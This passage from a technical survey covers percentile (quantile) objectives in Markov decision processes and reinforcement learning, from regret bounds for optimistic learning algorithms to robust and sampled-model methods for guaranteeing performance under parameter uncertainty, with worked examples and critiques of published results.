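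The faulty recursion finds the best action for each ζ, then takes the lowest result across all ζ. It uses the certain 0 when ζ is below 0.6 and the gamble when ζ is above 0.6, so the lowest result is 4, at ζ = 0.6. But a real agent has no ζ to respond to when it chooses its action in state 1.

Percentiles don't have this problem, because dividing the allowance among the next states is a maximisation, like choosing an action, and two maximisations can be done in either order. Hau and colleagues prove that the recursion is exact for percentiles, both for evaluating a fixed policy and for finding the best one. For the tail average, it is exact only for evaluating a fixed policy. They also examined a published recursion for entropic value-at-risk, a less common risk measure, and found that it fails even for evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that add the running total to the state still work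 for the tail average.

Hau and colleagues also corrected a detail in the Quantile MDP. If a fair coin pays 0 or 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median. The highest target that the agent meets with probability at least 0.5 is the highest median, 1, but Li and colleagues formally defined their objective as the lowest median, 0. With the condition Σ p_i ε_i ≤ ε, the recursion can ignore the branch that pays 0 and return 1. This is correct for the highest target, but the objective as Li and colleagues defined it needs a strict inequality.

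### Learning without knowing the probabilities

So far the agent has known the transition probabilities. In a 2018 article, Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Janson and Pavone showed how to learn from sampled runs instead. Their method handles the problem of maximising the mean subject to a minimum probability of reaching a target. In terms of rewards, it looks for policy parameters θ that maximise

E[R] + λ · (Pr(R ≥ y) − p),

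while raising the weight λ whenever the policy reaches the target too rarely and lowering it when the policy does so more often than necessary. The agent can estimate how the probability changes with θ from

∇ Pr(R ≥ y) = E[1{R ≥ y} · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)],

where the indicator 1{R ≥ y} is 1 if the run reaches the target and 0 if it misses. The transition probabilities do not appear because θ affects only the agent's choices. Chow and colleagues proved convergence to a locally optimal policy, which may be worse than the best one. Each run also adds only a hit or a miss to the estimate, so learning is slow when one of the two is rare.

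Hau et al. (2025), in *Q-Learning for Quantile MDPs*, adapted the percentile recursion to learning from samples. In small problems, their algorithm converged to the answer that dynamic programming gives when the probabilities are known, and did better than earlier algorithms. They proved that it converges but not how fast.

A bound on regret does measure the speed of learning. Regret is the total shortfall over T runs, or episodes:

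Regret(T) = Σ_t [y\* − y(π_t)],

where y(π_t) is the percentile that the policy in episode t achieves and y\* is the best achievable. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero.

Regret is harder to control for a percentile than for a mean because a tiny error in a probability can reverse the decision, as in the workshop's choice of machine. Suppose two actions each pay 100 or nothing. One pays nothing in 9.9% of runs and the other in 10.1%. Their means are 90.1 and 89.9, but at a guarantee level of 90% their percentiles are 100 and 0. After 10,000 trials of each action, the standard error of the difference between the two measured failure rates is about 0.42 percentage points, twice the true difference, so an agent with that much data could still easily choose the wrong action.

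### The first regret bound and its size

*Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced UCB-QRL, an algorithm that explores through optimism. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes and forms a set of models consistent with the data. For each action, the width of this set shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in the same state and at the same step. UCB-QRL then looks for the combination of model and policy with the highest percentile and follows that policy for one episode. If the model is too optimistic, the episode produces data that help to correct it.

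With S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most of order

(2/κ)^(H+1) · H · √(SATH · log(2SATH/δ))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The constant κ is the smallest probability that any policy gives to any single possible value of the remaining reward, from any point in a run. It is always positive in a finite problem with deterministic rewards, but it can be very small.

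The regret bound grows with the square root of T, as it does for the best algorithms that maximise the mean, but it also contains the factor (2/κ)^(H+1), which is about 2 × 10¹⁴ when κ = 0.1 and H = 10. No episode can lose more than H, so total regret never exceeds HT. With these values, the bound is smaller than HT only after more than 10²⁸ episodes. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the exponential dependence on H.

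UCB-QRL is also not yet a practical algorithm. It searches only models that satisfy the margin κ, so it needs κ as an input, even though the paper's discussion says that it doesn't. When κ is unknown, the paper suggests starting with a guess and lowering it if regret appears to grow linearly. But the agent cannot observe its regret without knowing the best achievable percentile. The paper also leaves designing an efficient search to future work, and its main text contains no experiments.

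### Smoothing the percentile

In August 2026, Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues published a successor, UCB-BQRL, that plans with a smoother objective. It replaces the percentile at tail share ε by an average of the percentiles just below it:

(1/β) · ∫ Q_u du, for u from ε − β to ε,

where Q_u is the percentile at tail share u and β is the width of the average. In the example with two actions, ε is 0.1. With β = 0.02, the better action scores 5 and the worse one 0, instead of 100 and 0. The ranking is the same, but a small error in the probabilities now changes the score much less.

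UCB-BQRL narrows the average over time by setting β_t = ε/log(e + t), with episodes numbered from zero. In episode 0, β equals ε, so the objective is exactly the tail average. As β shrinks, the objective gradually moves towards the percentile.

Its regret is at most of order

H · e^(ε/ρ) + (H²/ε) · √(SAT),

up to logarithmic factors. The constant ρ measures how close any policy is to a sudden drop in its percentile: it is the smallest reduction in the tail share that would lower the percentile of some policy. The first term covers the early episodes, in which β is still larger than ρ and the smoothed objective can differ from the true one.

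This bound no longer contains a factor raised to the power H, but ρ may shrink rapidly as runs get longer. If ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, the early phase lasts about 22,000 episodes. In the two-action example, ρ is 0.001, and the early phase lasts e^100 episodes, or about 10⁴³. The bound is very pessimistic in this case, since the smoothed objective ranks the two actions correctly all along.

The slow narrowing of β causes much of this delay, and the general theorem allows faster schedules. With β_t = ε/(1 + t)^(1/4), the early phase would last (ε/ρ)⁴ episodes, or 10⁸ in the same example, but the bound on regret would grow as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

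Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues also claim a lower bound of order (H/ρ) · √(AT) on the regret of any algorithm, for all T above a multiple of A/ρ². Their proof uses a problem much like the example above, in which one action fails with probability ε − ρ and all the others with probability ε + ρ. The argument is sound when T is close to A/ρ², because no algorithm can reliably identify the best action in so few trials. It can't be right for much larger T, because standard algorithms for choosing among uncertain options would pick a wrong action only about (A/ρ²) · log T times in this problem, which is far less than √(AT)/ρ when T is large enough. The valid part still shows that some problems need about A/ρ² episodes before learning can succeed.

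### A test on selling an asset

Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues tested UCB-BQRL on a seller who has ten periods to sell an asset. The first offer is always 5. In each period the seller accepts the current offer or waits for a new one, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24. A seller who never accepts gets nothing. The exact search over models and policies was impractical, so they used an approximation that considers only six models and keeps one distribution of future rewards for each state and period.

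The experiment used 2,000 episodes for each of three random seeds, with rewards scaled so that an offer of 24 counts as 1. For the median (ε = 0.5), the total shortfall was 1.15 for UCB-BQRL and 9.13 for UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm that maximises the mean. For ε = 0.9, where the target is a price that the seller gets in only 10% of runs, the shortfall was 0.79 for UCB-BQRL and 2.79 for UCBVI.

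The only cautious objective in the test was ε = 0.1, a 90% guarantee. The reported results for it include regret in the mean (229 for UCB-BQRL and 15.73 for UCBVI) but no shortfall in the percentile.

A short calculation indicates that the cautious policy was far from the best. A seller who accepts only offers of 19 or more fails only if all nine new offers are below 19, which has probability (19/25)⁹, or about 8.5%, so the seller can guarantee 19 at the 90% level. But the policy the paper displays for ε = 0.1 accepts anything from 14 upwards in the first period and even lower offers later. At most six in eleven of the offers it accepts are worth 19 or more, so it reaches 19 in at most 55% of runs.

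The likely cause is that the approximate planner uses the same tail share in every state and period, whereas the Quantile MDP changes it during the run. Applying a constant tail share of 0.1 by hand reproduces the threshold of 14 and yields a 90% guarantee of only 13.

The median result is doubtful for a similar reason. A seller who holds out for 23 gets it in 53% of runs, so the best median is at least 23. The policy shown accepts 22 in the first period and lower offers later, which limits its chance of reaching 23 to about 46%. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues measured the shortfalls against a reference value that was also calculated approximately and was probably too low. If it was, the reported 1.15 understates UCB-BQRL's shortfall.

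## Guaranteeing performance when the model is uncertain

A designer who must commit to a policy using limited data cannot rely on further episodes to correct a bad estimate. Delage and Mannor start from a common disappointment, in which the designer estimates a model, computes the best policy for it, and then finds that the policy performs quite differently in practice.

Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, measured such errors on data from a mail-order retailer of women's clothing, which had to decide when to send customers a catalogue. The MDP had only 64 states, one for each combination of how recently, how often and how heavily a customer had bought. Mannor and his collaborators drew 250 samples of 657,000 observations each and estimated the average value of a customer from each sample. The estimates ran from about $24 to $31, with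 a standard deviation of $2, so the error was about 7% even with a small model and a large data set.

Optimisation adds its own bias, because the policy that looks best is often one whose estimated value is too high. Suppose ten policies each succeed half the time and a designer tries each one 20 times. The best-looking policy will have an observed success rate of about 67% on average, but it will still succeed only half the time in use. To measure this bias in the catalogue problem, Mannor computed a policy on one part of the data and evaluated it on the rest.

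A designer could instead prepare for the worst model that the data allow, but the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* dismisses this worst-case objective as useless under the usual prior for transition probabilities. With that prior, no amount of data rules out any model completely, so the worst case never improves. Delage and Mannor propose the percentile as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. It lets the designer disregard the least favourable models, up to a total probability of ε.

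### A guarantee about the average

Delage and Mannor maximize the model-level percentile of a discounted return, which is the highest y such that some policy's expected return is at least y with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. This criterion accounts for the risk of errors in the model but not for randomness within a run.

This makes sense for the owner of Xu and Mannor's many identical machines. Suppose they expect a return of 10 per machine, with a standard deviation of 4 because the parameters are uncertain. Luck adds a standard deviation of 20 to the return of any single machine. Across 1,000 machines, the standard deviation from luck shrinks to 20/√1000, or about 0.6, but the error in the parameters doesn't shrink because it affects every machine alike. The average return per machine has a standard deviation of about 4.05, almost all of it from the parameters. For someone who owns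 one machine, the standard deviation is 20.4, and Delage and Mannor's guarantee would be badly misleading.

Checking a given policy is fairly easy. The designer draws, say, 1,000 models from the posterior and computes the policy's expected return in each, which only requires solving a set of linear equations. At a 90% guarantee level, y is roughly the 100th lowest result.

The guarantee also remains valid under the selection that caused trouble for the ten policies. The posterior already accounts for the data, so if the prior is right, the stated probability holds for whichever policy the designer picks after seeing the data.

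### When only the rewards are uncertain

Finding the best policy is much harder than checking one, except when the transition probabilities are known and the uncertainty about the rewards is normally distributed (Gaussian). In that case, the best policy can be found exactly and quickly.

Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Because the transitions are known, these numbers depend only on the policy. They satisfy a discounted version of the balance equation used for long-run averages:

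Σ_a x(t, a) = d(t) + γ · Σ_{s,a} P(t | s, a) · x(s, a) for every state t,

where d(t) is the probability of starting in t. Conversely, any non-negative x that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a).

The expected return is Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), a weighted sum of the uncertain rewards. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is itself normal. If the rewards have mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ, the expected return has mean xᵀm and variance xᵀΣx. A normal variable exceeds its mean minus z_p standard deviations with probability p, where z_p is 1.28 for p = 90% and 2.33 for p = 99%. The highest target that the policy can guarantee is therefore

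y = xᵀm − z_p · √(xᵀΣx).

The remaining problem is to maximise y over x subject to the balance equations. For guarantee levels of 50% or more, this is a second-order cone program, which resembles a linear program but may also limit the length of a vector. Here the vector is Σ^(1/2)x, and its length is the standard deviation of the expected return. Standard commercial software solves such programs efficiently. At 50%, z_p is zero and the problem reduces to the ordinary one of maximising the mean. Below 50%, the last term becomes a bonus for uncertainty, and the problem is no longer convex.

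Suppose policy A has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and policy B a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Guarantee level p | z_p | Target guaranteed by A | Target guaranteed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.7 | 5.7 |

The two guarantees are equal when 10 − 4z = 8 − z, which gives z = 2/3 and a guarantee level of just under 75%. A designer who wants more certainty than that should choose B.

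Mixing A and B can give a better guarantee than either alone. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, using A about 15% of the time and B otherwise guarantees 7.0 at the 90% level, compared with 6.7 for B alone. Xu and Mannor proved that randomising does not help to reach a target in a single run. It helps here because the expected return averages over the coin toss and errors in the two estimates partly cancel, much as spreading money over several shares reduces an investor's risk. The factory owner could get the same benefit by running 15% of the machines under A. The benefit shrinks if one mistake, such as a wrong guess about the price of spare parts, affects both estimates, and the covariance matrix includes this correlation.

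### Why other distributions are harder

For general distributions of the rewards, Delage and Mannor proved the problem NP-hard, even when the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

Suppose the posterior consists of 100 equally likely sets of rewards and the guarantee level is 90%. The policy may then miss the target under ten of them. Once the designer has chosen which ten, a linear program finds the best policy for the other 90. The difficulty is that there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten, and no known shortcut works in every case. The normal distribution avoids this search because a policy's mean and variance determine all of its percentiles.

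Even the cone program can become too large. Ghatrani (2021), in *Percentile and inverse optimization in Markov decision processes*, applied it to multi-armed bandits, in which an agent picks one of several "arms" at each step and only the chosen arm changes state. The MDP needs a state for every combination of the arms' states, so ten arms with five states each give almost 10 million. Ghatrani dropped the rule that the agent must pick exactly one arm per step and instead penalized breaking it. The problem then splits into one small part per arm, and its solution gives an upper bound on the true guarantee. That solution must still be converted into decisions that pick one arm at a time, and the three methods Ghatrani tried for this did not all perform equally well.

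### Repairing an old machine

Mannor's talk included a test of the Gaussian method on a factory machine whose age is divided into 50 states. Letting the machine age costs almost nothing in most states, N(0, 0.01), where the second number is the variance. A repair costs N(130, 1) in every state but the last, where it costs N(130, 20). In the last state, there is also an alternative that is cheaper on average but much less certain, at N(100, 800). Mannor compared a policy that ignored the uncertainty, a robust policy that guarded against the worst case, and a percentile policy, and plotted their discounted costs over thousands of runs.

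In the last state, the repair costs 130 on average and the alternative 100, so someone who looks only at the mean will choose the alternative. A 99% guarantee on a cost is an upper limit equal to the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations, which is about 140 for the repair and 166 for the alternative. If both options leave the machine in the same condition, the repair is the better choice at guarantee levels above about 90%. Repairing one step earlier would make the cost nearly certain, but the owner would have to pay it sooner, so an overly cautious policy wastes money.

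This calculation relies on the normal distribution. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) objects that the cone program needs the exact reward distribution as an input. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality still gives a guarantee, but √(p/(1 − p)) replaces z_p. At the 90% level this factor is 3 instead of 1.28, which lowers policy A's guarantee from 4.9 to −2 and policy B's from 6.7 to 5.

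Later researchers have used machine-replacement problems to test methods that need less information about the distribution. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) compares the normal model with several such alternatives. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) maximises the expected return under the least favourable distribution in a set. In the paper's simulations, this did better than either ignoring the uncertainty or planning for the worst parameters.

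### When the transitions are uncertain

Uncertain transition probabilities cause a further difficulty because the return is no longer a weighted sum of the unknowns. If a run can visit the same state many times, the return contains powers of that state's transition probabilities. According to *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021), even finding the policy with the best weighted average performance across several models is then NP-hard.

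Delage and Mannor therefore look for an approximate solution. They describe the uncertainty with Dirichlet distributions, which are distributions over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Each time the designer observes a move from s to t under action a, the update adds one to that move's count. The mean estimate of each probability is its count, including the prior's contribution, divided by the total count for that state and action.

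For a fixed policy, let P̂ be the matrix of mean transition probabilities, D the unknown error in it, and R the vector of expected rewards. The vector of expected returns from each starting state is

V = (I − γ(P̂ + D))⁻¹ R = V̂ + γX̂DV̂ + γ²X̂DX̂DV̂ + …,

where X̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ and V̂ = X̂R is the return in the mean model. The term with a single D averages to zero over the posterior, because the errors average to zero. The next term does not, since it contains products of errors. Keeping it and dropping the rest gives the second-order approximation

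F(π) = dᵀV̂ + γ² · dᵀX̂Q̂V̂,

where d is the vector of starting probabilities and Q̂ = E[DX̂D]. The designer can compute Q̂ from the posterior covariances of the transition probabilities. Delage and Mannor choose the policy that maximises F.

A machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently illustrates the effect of the extra term. If it survives each step with probability q, its expected return is 1/(1 − γq). If γ = 0.9 and a designer with a uniform prior on q sees the machine survive eight steps in a row, the posterior mean of q is 0.9, and the return under the mean model is 5.26. The exact average over the posterior is higher, at 6.08, because a very durable machine raises the average by more than a fragile one lowers it. The second-order approximation gives 6.23, which is much closer to the exact average than the mean model's 5.26.

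However, F approximates the mean over models, not the percentile. In this example q exceeds 0.774 with 90% probability, so the machine's 90% guarantee is only 3.30. Suppose the designer could instead use an old machine with a known return of 5.5. The guarantee and the simple estimate of 5.26 both favour the old machine, but the second-order approximation favours the new one. With so little data, the correction for uncertainty leads a cautious designer to choose the riskier machine.

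### How much data the approximation needs

Delage and Mannor's theorem applies when data are plentiful. Let N\* be the smallest number of observations for any pair of state and action. For tail shares up to one half, the guarantee of the policy that maximises F falls short of the best possible guarantee by at most an amount of order

1/√(εN\*).

This form comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that the percentile lies within about 1/√ε standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N\*, so with enough data every policy's guarantee is close to its mean. A policy with a nearly optimal mean therefore also has a nearly optimal guarantee.

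The same reasoning shows that the theorem holds even for a rough approximation. F does not contain ε, so it selects the same policy whether the guarantee level is 60% or 99%. The second-order term shrinks in proportion to 1/N\*, faster than the error bound, so maximising the return in the mean model without this term would give a bound of the same order. F can therefore have an advantage only when there is a moderate amount of data and the second-order term is still large enough to matter.

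The bound depends on the least-tried action in the least-visited state. To halve it, the designer needs four times as many observations of that action, and moving from a 90% to a 99% guarantee at the same accuracy takes ten times as many. Records of past decisions often have no observations of some actions in some states. N\* is then zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Behzadian and colleagues recommend hierarchical priors when data are scarce, because they let observations in one state inform the estimates for similar states.

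Maximising F is also a non-convex problem, so a solver may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, global search methods have still found useful policies in practice. In 2007 Mannor put the practical limit at about 1,000 states.

Delage and Mannor's machine problem for uncertain transitions has ten states, eight for stages of wear and two for repairs. As *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes it, the machine earns 20 per step in the first seven stages and nothing in the eighth. A normal repair earns 18 and a long one 10, so a normal repair earns only 2 less than a working step, while a machine in the eighth stage earns 20 less. Whether to repair early depends on how fast the machine wears and how often a repair turns into a long one, and the owner has to estimate both probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Process* computed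 the best policy for one set of estimates, with a discount factor of 0.8, and found that the policy performed worse even when the true probabilities differed only slightly from the estimates.

### Deciding which data to buy

A designer who finds the guarantee too low can sometimes raise it by collecting more data before choosing a policy. *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (Delage and Mannor, 2007) proposes a strategy for spending money, time or computation to reduce uncertainty in the parameters. Under the percentile criterion, the value of data is how much they can be expected to raise the guarantee.

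In the example of policies A and B, the best guarantee at the 90% level without mixing them is 6.7, from B. Suppose the designer can run a trial that measures the expected return of either policy with a standard error of 2. A trial of A would reduce the standard deviation of A's expected return from 4 to 1.8. If A's estimated mean were then above 9, A would have the better guarantee and the designer would switch to it; otherwise the designer would stay with B. Averaged over the possible results, the best guarantee rises from 6.7 to 8.7, so the trial is worth up to 2 units of return. The same trial of B, the policy the designer would currently use, would raise the guarantee by only 0.14 on average, because B's return is already fairly certain.

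The trial of A is worth about 0.64 to a designer who maximises the mean, a third of its value to the cautious designer, because the former already prefers A and would switch away from it only if the new estimate fell below 8.

More data can also lower a guarantee. If a trial of B gave a result one standard deviation below expectations, B's guarantee would drop from 6.7 to 6.4, even though the designer would know more about B.

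## Computing policies for an uncertain model

When a designer cannot collect more data, only a better policy can raise the guarantee. Delage and Mannor's approximation selects the same policy at every guarantee level, so it does not search for the policy with the best guarantee. Later methods take the level into account. Some maximise a lower bound on the guarantee, while others replace the posterior with a sample of models and search for the best policy across the sample.

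### Planning for the worst model in a set

The usual lower bound comes from a robust MDP, in which the transition probabilities can take any values in an ambiguity set 𝒫. Its solution is the policy with the best return against the worst member of the set:

ρ̂ = max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P).

Suppose the set contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. When it does, the robust policy's return is at least ρ̂, its return under the worst model in the set. The policy therefore meets the target ρ̂ at guarantee level 1 − ε, so the best achievable guarantee y\* is at least ρ̂. It can be much higher, because a policy may also do well in models outside the set, while the bound depends only on models inside it.

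For general sets, finding the robust policy is itself NP-hard. It becomes easy when the set is rectangular, which means that it consists of a separate set 𝒫(s, a) for each state and action, and that a bad choice in one of them does not restrict the choice in any other. The designer can then repeat the update

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_t p(t) · [r(s, a, t) + γ · v(t)]

until the values settle. This would not work if a single unknown, such as the quality of a batch of steel, determined how fast a machine wears in every state. The worst quality for one state might be a good one for another, so the minimum could no longer be taken one state at a time.

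Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues point out in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models* that rectangular sets make the policy cautious, because it has to prepare for the worst values everywhere at once. Suppose a production line has 25 stages, and the expected profit of each is uncertain, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The errors partly cancel, so the total has a standard deviation of 5, and there is a 90% probability that it is no more than 6.4 below its mean. A rectangular set needs a lower limit for each stage. For all 25 limits to hold together with 90% probability, each must hold with about 99.6% probability, so each is set 2.65 standard deviations below the stage's mean. The robust return is the sum of these limits, which is 66 below the mean, a margin about ten times as large as necessary.

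Behzadian and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method, which they call impractical when there are many states and actions. Each of the S × A sets may exclude the true transition probabilities with probability at most ε/(SA), so the probability that at least one set does so is at most ε. With 50 states, 5 actions and a 95% guarantee, the limit for each set is 1 in 5,000.

### Making the set narrow where it matters

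The shape of each set is easier to improve. Suppose an agent takes one step and ends in one of three states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), with a mean of about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. If q is the probability of the third state, the expected return is 0.25 − 1.25q, which is 0.19 at the posterior mean.

In *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) built a standard ambiguity set for this example at the 80% level. It contains every list of probabilities whose absolute differences from the mean add up to at most 0.277. The worst list in the set moves about 0.14 of probability from a good state to the bad one, which raises q to 0.18 and lowers the return to 0.025.

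Nearly all of that 0.277 comes from uncertainty about how the probability divides between the two good states. Since both give the same reward, this uncertainty does not affect the return. But the standard set still lets the adversary use the whole 0.277 to make the bad state more likely.

Behzadian and colleagues turn this observation into a bound. Let z(t) = r(s, a, t) + γ · v̂(t) be the value of moving to state t, where v̂ is the robust value function. The span of a set is the largest difference in expected z between any two of its members. They prove that

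0 ≤ y\* − ρ̂ ≤ (largest span of any set) / (1 − γ).

A set can therefore be arbitrarily wide in directions that leave the expected z unchanged. Earlier researchers tried to minimise the sets' volume, which does not predict the loss well.

Behzadian and colleagues narrow the sets in the direction of z by measuring distance from the mean as Σ w(t) · |p(t) − p̄(t)|, with a weight w(t) for each next state t. Their algorithm first solves the mean model to get approximate values. It then gives larger weights to states whose values are far from the median, so that the adversary can't change their probabilities much. Changing the weights can leave the true model outside the set, so the last step resizes each set until it again covers the required share of posterior samples. Behzadian and colleagues know of no tractable way to choose the weights and enforce the coverage in one step, and the result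 may not be the best possible set.

They tested the method on five problems with a 95% guarantee. The loss below is the best return in the mean model minus the certified return, divided by the absolute value of that best return.

| Problem | States | Loss with equal weights | Loss with chosen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (swimming against a current) | 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Machine replacement | 10 | 1.56 | 0.41 |
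| Pest population | 50 | 5.24 | 1.84 |
| Inventory | 30 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 200 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The loss fell by a factor of 2.8 (geometric mean). In the cart-pole problem, the certified return rose from 23% to 88% of the mean model's return. In the inventory problem, it rose only from 3% to 10%, which is probably too low to justify deploying the policy.

Behzadian and colleagues also derived a version that needs no prior. Its 95% confidence level refers to the data sets that the true model might have produced, as in an ordinary confidence interval. With this version, the average improvement was a factor of 1.6, and the pest and cart-pole results barely changed with the same distance measure. Behzadian and colleagues concede that these bounds need a lot of data to be useful.

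### Taking the percentile inside the update

Lobo and colleagues avoid building a set. They replace the minimum in the robust update with a percentile over the posterior:

v(s) = max over a of the α-percentile of Σ_t P̃(t | s, a) · [r(s, a, t) + γ · v(t)],

where P̃ is the random transition model and α is the share of models allowed to fall below the percentile. In practice, the designer draws a few thousand models from the posterior. For each state and action, the algorithm computes the next-step value in every sampled model, finds the α-percentile of these values, and keeps the best action. Each sweep shrinks the remaining error by a factor of at least γ, so the values converge.

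The example with three end states has only one step and one action, so the update gives the exact percentile. Lobo and colleagues report 0.17, but the correct figure is slightly lower. The probability q of the bad state exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^20, so q stays below 0.077 in 80% of models, and the guarantee is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077 = 0.153. This is still far above the 0.025 from the standard set. Behzadian and colleagues use the same example and report 0.16 for their reshaped set, which is also slightly higher than any valid bound. Sampling error may explain both figures, since an estimate from 100 posterior samples has a standard error of about 0.012.

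With more than one state, the update gives a lower bound on the policy's return if α = ε/S. The proof starts from the final values v̂, which are fixed given the data. In each state, the chosen action's next-step value is at least v̂(s) in all but a share ε/S of models. The inequality therefore holds in all S states at once in at least a share 1 − ε of models. In any such model, following the policy for one step and then collecting v̂ is worth at least v̂. Repeating the argument shows that the policy's true return is also at least v̂.

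The advantage over an ambiguity set is that the bound has to hold only for one list of values, v̂. A conventional set has to protect against every possible list. Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, any such set must extend further than theirs in at least one direction, by a factor of

√(χ²_{S−1, 1−α}) / z_{1−α},

where the numerator uses the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom and z is the normal quantile. At α = 0.05, this factor is about 1.9 for 5 states and 5.0 for 50. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of states.

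They also bound the loss. With N observations and an approximately normal posterior, the certified return is below the best possible guarantee by at most about

2 · z · σ / ((1 − γ) · √N),

where z is the normal quantile at 1 − ε/S, and σ measures the largest uncertainty in any next-step value. The tail share matters less here than in Delage and Mannor's bound. With 50 states, moving from a 90% to a 99% guarantee raises this bound by 23%, whereas theirs more than triples. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is still a problem for patient agents, since it equals 100 when γ = 0.99.

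The method does not account for errors that cancel between states. On the 25-stage production line, it would use the same 2.65 standard deviations for each stage and again subtract 66 in total. Lobo and colleagues say their main limitation is that they do not consider correlations across states and actions, and they see no tractable percentile update that would fix this.

They trained policies on one group of posterior models and measured the 5th percentile of expected return on another. The last column of the table gives results for a "soft-robust" method, which they describe as maximising the mean return over models.

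| Problem | Percentile update | Best ambiguity set | Soft-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 68.5 | 67.9 | 61.8 |
| Inventory | 458.0 | 454.1 | 460.6 |
| Pest population, version 1 | −3,102 | −5,290 | −3,647 |
| Pest population, version 2 | −4,577 | −5,408 | −6,933 |

Nearly all of the advantage over ambiguity sets comes from the two pest problems, which differ in the number of posterior samples. The difference on RiverSwim is well within the margin of error. The soft-robust method did slightly better than the percentile update on the inventory problem even at this strict level, and when Lobo and colleagues relaxed the guarantee to 70%, it also did better on RiverSwim and one of the pest problems.

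These scores are more informative than certified returns for choosing a method, because a designer does not have to accept the certified number and can check any method's policy on fresh draws from the posterior. For the production line, this check would show a margin of about 6.4 instead of 66. A loose bound then does harm only if it leads the algorithm to the wrong policy.

### Searching sampled models exactly

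Sampled models also allow an exact search. Suppose the designer has n models with probabilities p₁, …, p_n. The problem is to choose one policy π, a target y, and a 0–1 variable k_m for each model so as to

maximise y, subject to Σ p_m · k_m ≥ 1 − ε and ρ(π, m) ≥ y for every model with k_m = 1.

Each sampled model is complete, so the samples preserve correlations between states and no rectangular set is needed. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines 0–1 choices with continuous variables, and applies it to a relief agency deciding how many vehicle loads of supplies to order. The agency's stocks spoil, and both demand and donations are uncertain.

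Before the main search, a preparatory step computes the lowest and highest possible cost in each model separately. If even the lowest cost in a model exceeds a cost limit that a known policy achieves at the required level, the search can count that model as missing the target. If the highest cost is below every achievable limit, the model will always meet the target. With this and other preparatory steps, the solver finished 146 of 225 test problems within an hour at the 95% level, compared with 60 without them. The problems had 50 to 1,000 models, 6 to 16 states and 3 to 5 actions. With 16 states and 5 actions, the solver usually ran out of time even with 50 models.

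The 95% cost limit was on average 3.8% lower than for a policy computed from the mean parameters, and up to 23% lower for some problem sizes. Compared with a policy that minimised the average cost across all the models, the advantage was smaller, at most 5.3% in the problems with 50 or 100 models. So for this agency, planning with several models may matter more than the choice of objective. Randomised policies can be strictly better for this criterion, but they gained no more than 0.65%. Requiring the agency never to send for more vehicles when it has more stock helped more. It cut the search time, and the resulting policy was almost always at least as good as the best one the full search found.

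Mixed-integer programs of this kind need large constants to switch constraints on and off, which weaken the solver's bounds. Steimle and colleagues proposed a branch-and-bound search that avoids these constants. The search first computes the best policy for each model separately, which is easy and gives an upper bound on the value of any single shared policy. It then picks a state and time step, creates a branch for each possible action there, and solves every model again with that action fixed. It discards any branch whose upper bound is below the value of a policy already found. When the objective was the weighted average over models, this search solved 409 of 480 small machine-maintenance problems within five minutes, while the mixed-integer methods solved 50.

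Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, in *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes*, extended the branch-and-bound search to infinite-horizon problems and to the percentile objective, which requires changing only how the upper bound is calculated. They tested it on Delage and Mannor's repair problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 to 100 models. Branch and bound solved 807 of 810 problems within five minutes each, while mixed-integer programming solved 312. The three that branch and bound failed to solve were worst-case problems. It solved all 540 problems with guarantee levels of 90% and 75%, of which mixed-integer programming solved 125.

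These are still small problems. With ten states and four actions, there are about a million policies, few enough to try them all. For the weighted average, Ahluwalia and colleagues solved none of their random problems with 50 or more states within five minutes, although the remaining gaps averaged 7% to 16%.

The solution is also exact only for the sampled models. With 100 models and a 90% guarantee, the search can ignore the ten models on which its chosen policy does worst, but a new sample will contain different models. The percentile computed on the original sample therefore tends to be too high, and the designer should again check the policy on fresh draws.

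### Offline methods in 2026

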